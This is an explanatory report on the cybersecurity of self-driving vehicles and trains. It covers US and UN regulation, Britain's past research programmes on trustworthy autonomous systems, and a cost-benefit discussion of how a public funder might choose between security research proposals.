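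Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026, which would expand NHTSA's authority over self-driving vehicles and replace many state rules. A 2017 bill of the same name, which passed the House but not the Senate, would have required makers to have a written cybersecurity plan before selling such vehicles. The 2026 bill's effect on security will depend partly on whether any final law requires a similar plan, and partly on how much power it leaves to states such as California, which barred Waymo from its freeways in November.

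### Parts from China and Russia

The United States has one binding security rule for connected cars, and it concerns who supplied the parts. In January 2025 the Department of Commerce banned certain connectivity equipment and automated driving software from companies with a sufficient link to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Makers must declare that they comply. The rule also bars carmakers under Chinese or Russian control from selling new connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there. It covers passenger vehicles but not heavy trucks such as Aurora's.

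The ban is based on the view that a government could force a supplier to hand over data or tamper with an update. Inspectors might never find a hidden function in millions of lines of code, so excluding the supplier can be more reliable than testing its product. The dispute over Newag's trains shows how long such a function could go unnoticed and how hard it is to establish who put it there.

But a supplier's nationality is a crude measure of security. The ban removes a sound Chinese component while leaving a badly written American one on sale, and it would not have prevented the Jeep takeover or the flaws at Kia and Subaru. Regulation 155 makes carmakers assess the risks from every supplier, whatever its country, but it relies on them to find out what a supplier might be hiding. A regulator worried about both flawed components and deceptive suppliers would need both kinds of rule.

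### Does approval reward paperwork?

Regulation 155 deliberately makes authorities check most things from documents, which critics can object to. In 2019 a co-chair of the drafting group said the group did not aim to specify technical solutions or prevent every kind of attack (GlobalAutoRegs). The alternative is to write fixed technical tests into law, as China partly does. An authority can easily repeat such tests and compare the results, but the tests become outdated as attackers find new methods, and a manufacturer may do no more than the tests require.

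What authorities check on paper and what they test themselves differs at each stage:

| Stage | On paper or by interview | By its own test |
|---|---|---|
| Company certificates for security and updates | Processes, responsibilities and records | Not a test of a particular car |
| Security of the vehicle type | Risk assessment, defences and the maker's test results | A sample of the defences, on a car |
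| Automated driving under Regulation 185 | Safety management, safety case and evidence from tests | Selected driving scenarios, on a road, on a track or in simulation |

The weakest point is how the authority chooses which defences to test. Suppose the maker's assessment lists 60 risks, 15 of them rated high, and the authority has time for ten tests. It spends eight on the high risks and two on the other 45. Each high risk then has a 53% chance of being tested (8 ÷ 15). If the maker has wrongly rated a high risk as low, its chance drops to about 4% (2 ÷ 45). An honest mistake, like the five-week estimate that lowered the invented company's rating for false advice, could therefore leave the car unprotected and make the authority less likely to test for the problem. Authorities could reduce this problem by rating some of the risks themselves before they read the maker's figures.

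Approval also doesn't cover products that owners add later. Only vehicle makers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, so a car stereo bought from a shop, like the Alpine model that its maker declined to patch, doesn't go through the check. Britain has proposed approvals for components, but the latest version of the proposal covers only those that connect to the power supply or read data through approved interfaces.

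Porsche's withdrawal of two models from the EU is the best evidence that approval is more than paperwork, because writing more documents would have been much cheaper. But this was one company's decision about old cars, and most makers adapted or replaced their models without explaining what they had changed.

Public records could provide better evidence, but the yearly reports under Regulation 155 go to the authority, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish them. If an authority never refuses a car, it may be too lenient, or makers may have repaired their cars before applying. Authorities could help outsiders tell which by publishing how many vehicle types failed a test at the first attempt and how many makers then changed the design. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA regards the new rules for automated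 driving as a beginning and expects the true test to come from experience on the road. For security, that experience will have to include reports of weaknesses and of both failed and successful attacks.

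## Deciding which research to fund

A public funder that could spend £10 million on research into the security of self-driving vehicles, and has far more proposals than it can pay for, must first decide whether the subject deserves the money more than other ways of making travel safer. It must then choose which proposals to back. Earlier programmes offer some evidence on both questions, though less than one would expect from the size of their budgets.

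### How the subject became a priority

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, drew up an early agenda for making AI dependable. More than 8,000 people have signed the open letter that went with it, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Four of the paper's questions concern the computer science. They are easy to apply to a robotaxi whose software limits remote movement to 2 miles an hour:

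- **Verification:** did the maker build the system right? A proof can show that the limiter never returns a higher speed.
- **Validity:** did it build the right system? Even 2 miles an hour may be too fast if a child is sitting against the wheel.
- **Security:** can an unauthorised person interfere, for example with a stolen staff account?
- **Control:** if the system turns out to be wrong, can people still stop and correct it?

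The paper presents its topics as examples and doesn't specify how much money each should get. A funder can use the four questions to see what a proposal leaves out, but not to decide how to divide a budget.

Larger programmes with different starting points followed. DARPA, whose HACMS programme had protected a helicopter's flight controls with verified software, began Assured Autonomy in 2017. HACMS dealt with hand-written code, while Assured Autonomy dealt with machines that learn from data and may later meet scenes unlike any in their training. The new programme proposed continuing the assurance case after launch, with monitors checking whether the original assumptions still hold. Contractors tried this on machines including underwater robots and an aircraft that used a camera to follow a taxiway. The programme produced mostly papers and software tools, so it is hard to trace whether any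 maker of cars or trains uses them.

In Britain, Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds engineering safety, pledged £10 million in 2017 for a programme on the safety of robots and autonomous systems. The University of York added £2 million, and the programme ran from 2018 to 2023.

The government's research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), started the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme (TAS) in 2020. It grew out of a scheme called Big Ideas at one of UKRI's research councils, according to UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*. A hub at Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London coordinated the work. Six research groups, or nodes, each studied one theme: verifiability (led from Leicester), security (Lancaster), functionality (Bristol), resilience (York), trust (Heriot-Watt), and governance and regulation (Edinburgh).

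The same council's portfolio in AI technologies grew from £56 million in 2016 to £128 million in 2022, according to an interview published by the University of York.

### What the money bought

| | York programme | TAS as a whole | TAS security node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £12 million | £33.9 million | Part of the TAS total |
| Aim | Showing that autonomous systems are safe | Autonomous systems that are safe, reliable, resilient and ethical | Securing such systems, their operation and their users |
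| Reported output | 169 papers, 26 trial projects, over 1,000 people trained | A research community and projects from hospital triage to music | 62 publications and a spin-out company |
| Best evidence of use | Contributions to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications | Companies and government departments took part | Companies paid for researchers |

The York figures are the University of York's own account of its work, in *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. Its trial projects were cheap. They cost just over £5.5 million altogether, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*, or about £210,000 each, and covered fields including shipping, space and healthcare. Contributions to standards are good evidence that research is being used, because assessors and manufacturers have to read standards,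 but they don't show that any vehicle became safer.

The security node, shared between Lancaster and Cranfield universities, described its results in its final report, TAS-S (2024). By October 2024 its 62 publications had 219 citations, about 3.5 each. That is a modest number, but many of the publications were less than a year old. The contributions from companies are more informative. The defence company Leonardo paid part of the cost of two research fellows, and Thales and Saab together funded three doctoral students. Companies seldom pay for work they consider useless, although they may have paid partly to recruit the students.

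All three companies work in defence and aerospace, and much of the node's technical research was on drones and aircraft. For example, it used the flight movements of drone swarms to generate encryption keys and tested defences for software that recognises runways. Its main partner on roads was National Highways, which runs England's motorways. In a survey of 429 members of National Highways' customer panel, 57% opposed connected and autonomous vehicles and about one in five supported them. The survey measured trust, which a road operator can use for planning, but it did not test whether a car would withstand an attack.

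The node also lists its contribution to ISO 39003, a 2023 standard on ethical considerations in the safety of autonomous vehicles. This deserves less credit than it seems to. Drafting began in October 2019, a year before the node existed, and the standard covers only level 5 vehicles, which nobody sells. It sets out ethical questions for designers to consider but does not answer them, and companies can certify themselves against it.

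TAS as a whole was broader still. Two of the 26 exhibition stands at its closing event in March 2024 had security in their titles, according to the programme brochure, TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024). Others showed a robot for autistic children and a system for spotting forest pests. Speakers came from the self-driving companies Wayve and Oxa and from the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales. Their presence shows that industry and lawmakers were listening, but a changed product or rule would be stronger evidence of the programme's influence.

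The independent evaluation of the £831 million Strategic Priorities Fund, about 4% of which went to TAS, doesn't settle the matter. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)* (2026), written for UKRI, found that policy documents cited the fund's publications more often than those from other UKRI grants (1.71 against 1.20, where 1 is the British average). But the fund's figure is an average across subjects from mental health to space weather. The technical annex, Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026), contains case studies of eight programmes, none of them TAS.

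The evaluators had hoped to draw on evaluations of the individual programmes, but by the end of April 2025 only five of the 34 had finished a final impact evaluation, although 13 were still running. Technopolis also expects results to take two to three years to appear after a programme ends, which for TAS means 2026 or 2027.

RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews TAS together with similar French and German efforts. It concludes that moving their methods into mainstream industry remains a significant challenge, because general toolkits often don't meet the certification requirements of high-risk industries and small companies can't easily afford the audits. This admission is more believable because RAi UK's chief executive, Gopal Ramchurn, directed the TAS hub and so had reason to present its influence favourably.

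### What followed

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is the nearest successor to the TAS hub. It covers AI in general, including language models, education and healthcare. In its annual report, RAi UK (2025) estimates that it has attracted at least £3 million in further grants. In 2025 it partnered with the European Trustworthy AI Association, which tries to connect research with standards and industry.

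York's programme became the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a £10 million partnership. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists the foundation's grant as £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028. If that includes the £10 million pledged in 2017, the foundation has added roughly £4 million, and the rest of the partnership's money comes from elsewhere. The centre has published a method for building a single safety argument that covers the technical and social aspects of a whole AI system (Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*). It also works with DNV on autonomous ships, a project that supports two doctoral students (DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy*).

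The successor project closest to robotaxis is small. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), an entry in a database of AI grants, lists a £460,000 grant from the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to York to study how to assure advanced AI models in automated driving.

None of these is a programme for the security of vehicles. Some of the Lancaster node's work continues in an £11 million centre for future mobile networks, and its spin-out, Mindgard, sells security for AI systems. A funder of research on securing cars or trains would therefore be filling a gap, at least in Britain, though the gap may not be worth filling.

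### How much priority it deserves

The case for prioritizing vehicle security is that the stakes grow with time. Fleets of robotaxis that share software are expanding, and a weak design chosen today could still be in use in the 2040s. Outsiders have also tested very little of what is on sale. Only a minority of the attack studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed included real-world tests, and independent tests on a commercial robotaxi are rarer still.

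Companies have a reason to protect their own fleets, but less reason to pay for research that their competitors can use. A vehicle maker that discovers a weakness in one kind of laser scanner pays for all of the work, while every other buyer of that scanner benefits. Public money makes most sense for this kind of research.

One argument against funding security research is that, as of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone being injured because somebody hacked an autonomous vehicle. The World Health Organization estimates that ordinary road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year. A funder that only wants to save lives could pay for safer junctions or speed enforcement and measure the effect within a few years.

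The empty record is weaker evidence than it looks, since until recently there were few such vehicles to attack. A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. If *p* is the yearly probability of a serious attack on a fleet, *D* the number of deaths it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that a project removes, and *y* the number of years the benefit lasts, then

lives saved = *p* × *D* × *r* × *y*

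In an invented example, an attack would kill 200 people, and a £1 million project would remove 5% of the risk for 15 years. The project would save 150 × *p* lives on average, where *p* is the annual probability of an attack. If ordinary road-safety work saves one life for every £2 million, spending the £1 million there would save half a life. The security project is therefore the better choice if *p* is above 0.33%, or one in 300. Nobody can say whether the true annual probability is one in 100 or one in 3,000, and sensible people can disagree about funding for that reason alone.

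The project's effect, *r*, is also uncertain, but there is some evidence about it. Published attacks mostly failed when Wang and colleagues tried them on production cars, and research that holds only for academic models removes little risk from real vehicles. If *r* is 0.5% instead of 5%, the project is worth its cost only if an attack is ten times as likely, about one in 30 a year. Funders can influence *r* through the projects they choose, though they can do little about *p*.

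Supporters can also argue that an attack would do indirect harm by shutting down a service that prevents crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes over 271 million miles, or about 3.1 per million miles. If half a million rides a week average five miles each (an invented length), a four-week shutdown after an attack would lead to about 31 more injury crashes, provided that the passengers switched to cars driven by people. The argument depends on Waymo's own comparison with human drivers. It also supports any measure that keeps the service running, such as more staff for emergencies, as much as it supports research.

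Some security problems, such as the brake link on North American freight trains, need new equipment rather than more research. Outsiders have interfered with trains in service in Poland and Taiwan, yet much of the academic literature concerns cameras and laser scanners on cars. A funder guided by actual incidents would give research on securing railway messages a larger share of funding than its share of published papers. That research could include, for instance, emergency alarms that can check a sender without ever blocking a genuine warning.

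On balance, this research deserves steady funding at the scale of the York programme, but the evidence does not support taking large sums from ordinary road safety.

### Two proposals on the same desk

In the first of two invented proposals, a university asks for £150,000 to develop a new pattern that hides road signs from a publicly available detection model. In the second, a group asks for £600,000 to test the best published attacks on 12 car models now on sale and to repeat the tests a year later.

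The funder can begin by asking who would act differently because of the result. With the second proposal's result, makers of vulnerable cars could repair them, and approval authorities could learn which defences to include in their sample tests. The first proposal's result might interest other researchers, but a carmaker couldn't tell from it whether its own cars were affected.

The projects also differ in what others would learn if they failed. If the new pattern doesn't work, the first team will probably have nothing to publish. If none of the published attacks works on any of the 12 models, that is still a useful finding, because makers could spend their effort elsewhere.

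It also matters whether the result fills a shortage. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) classifies 237 papers on attacks against image-reading models. Of the 64 published since 2020 that deal specifically with autonomous systems, 32 are mainly about defences, 17 about attacks and only four about datasets or benchmarks. The review doesn't cover every paper, but it suggests that ways to compare results are scarcer than new attacks or defences.

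The second proposal needs a better design than most such studies have had. With three runs per test, an attack that works one time in five would go unnoticed 51% of the time (0.8³). With ten runs, that falls to 11%. Testing 12 models against six altered signs, ten times each, would take 720 runs, or 60 hours on a track at five minutes a run, which is affordable. The team should measure whether the car brakes or steers differently, as well as what its dashboard shows.

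Even a well-designed study would have limits. If the team picks the 12 models at random and none fails, as many as 22% of models on the market could still be vulnerable (1 − 0.05^(1/12), at 95% confidence). An update can make the results obsolete within weeks, which is why the repeat matters. The team would also learn little about robotaxis, though the funder could offer extra money if an operator lends a car or its computer for tests on a closed track. Before the work starts, the funder should settle the rules for disclosure, including when the team may name a vulnerable model whose maker does nothing.

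The second proposal costs four times as much, so the first would be better value if it were more than a quarter as likely to lead to a change in real vehicles. That seems very unlikely for one more sign pattern. It would be more plausible if the team targeted a new kind of driving software not yet used in cars, such as models that read text in the street. An early warning could change a design before thousands of vehicles depended on it, and a public model might be the only one available to test. The funder should reject the first proposal as written and invite the team to target such a system, with a carmaker or supplier agreeing in advance to check the result on its own software.

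Proposals for defences need a similar test. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues score defences on whether they work in real time, adapt to new threats, make decisions that can be explained and use few resources. A defence that takes a second to process each image is too slow for a car, however well it performs on a dataset.

The funder should also set aside money to find out what became of the projects. One per cent of the TAS budget, £339,000, would pay for a small team to go back to the manufacturers, railways and regulators two or three years after the last grant and ask which products, test procedures or rules changed because of the research. The team should work for neither the universities nor the funder, since both would want a favourable answer.
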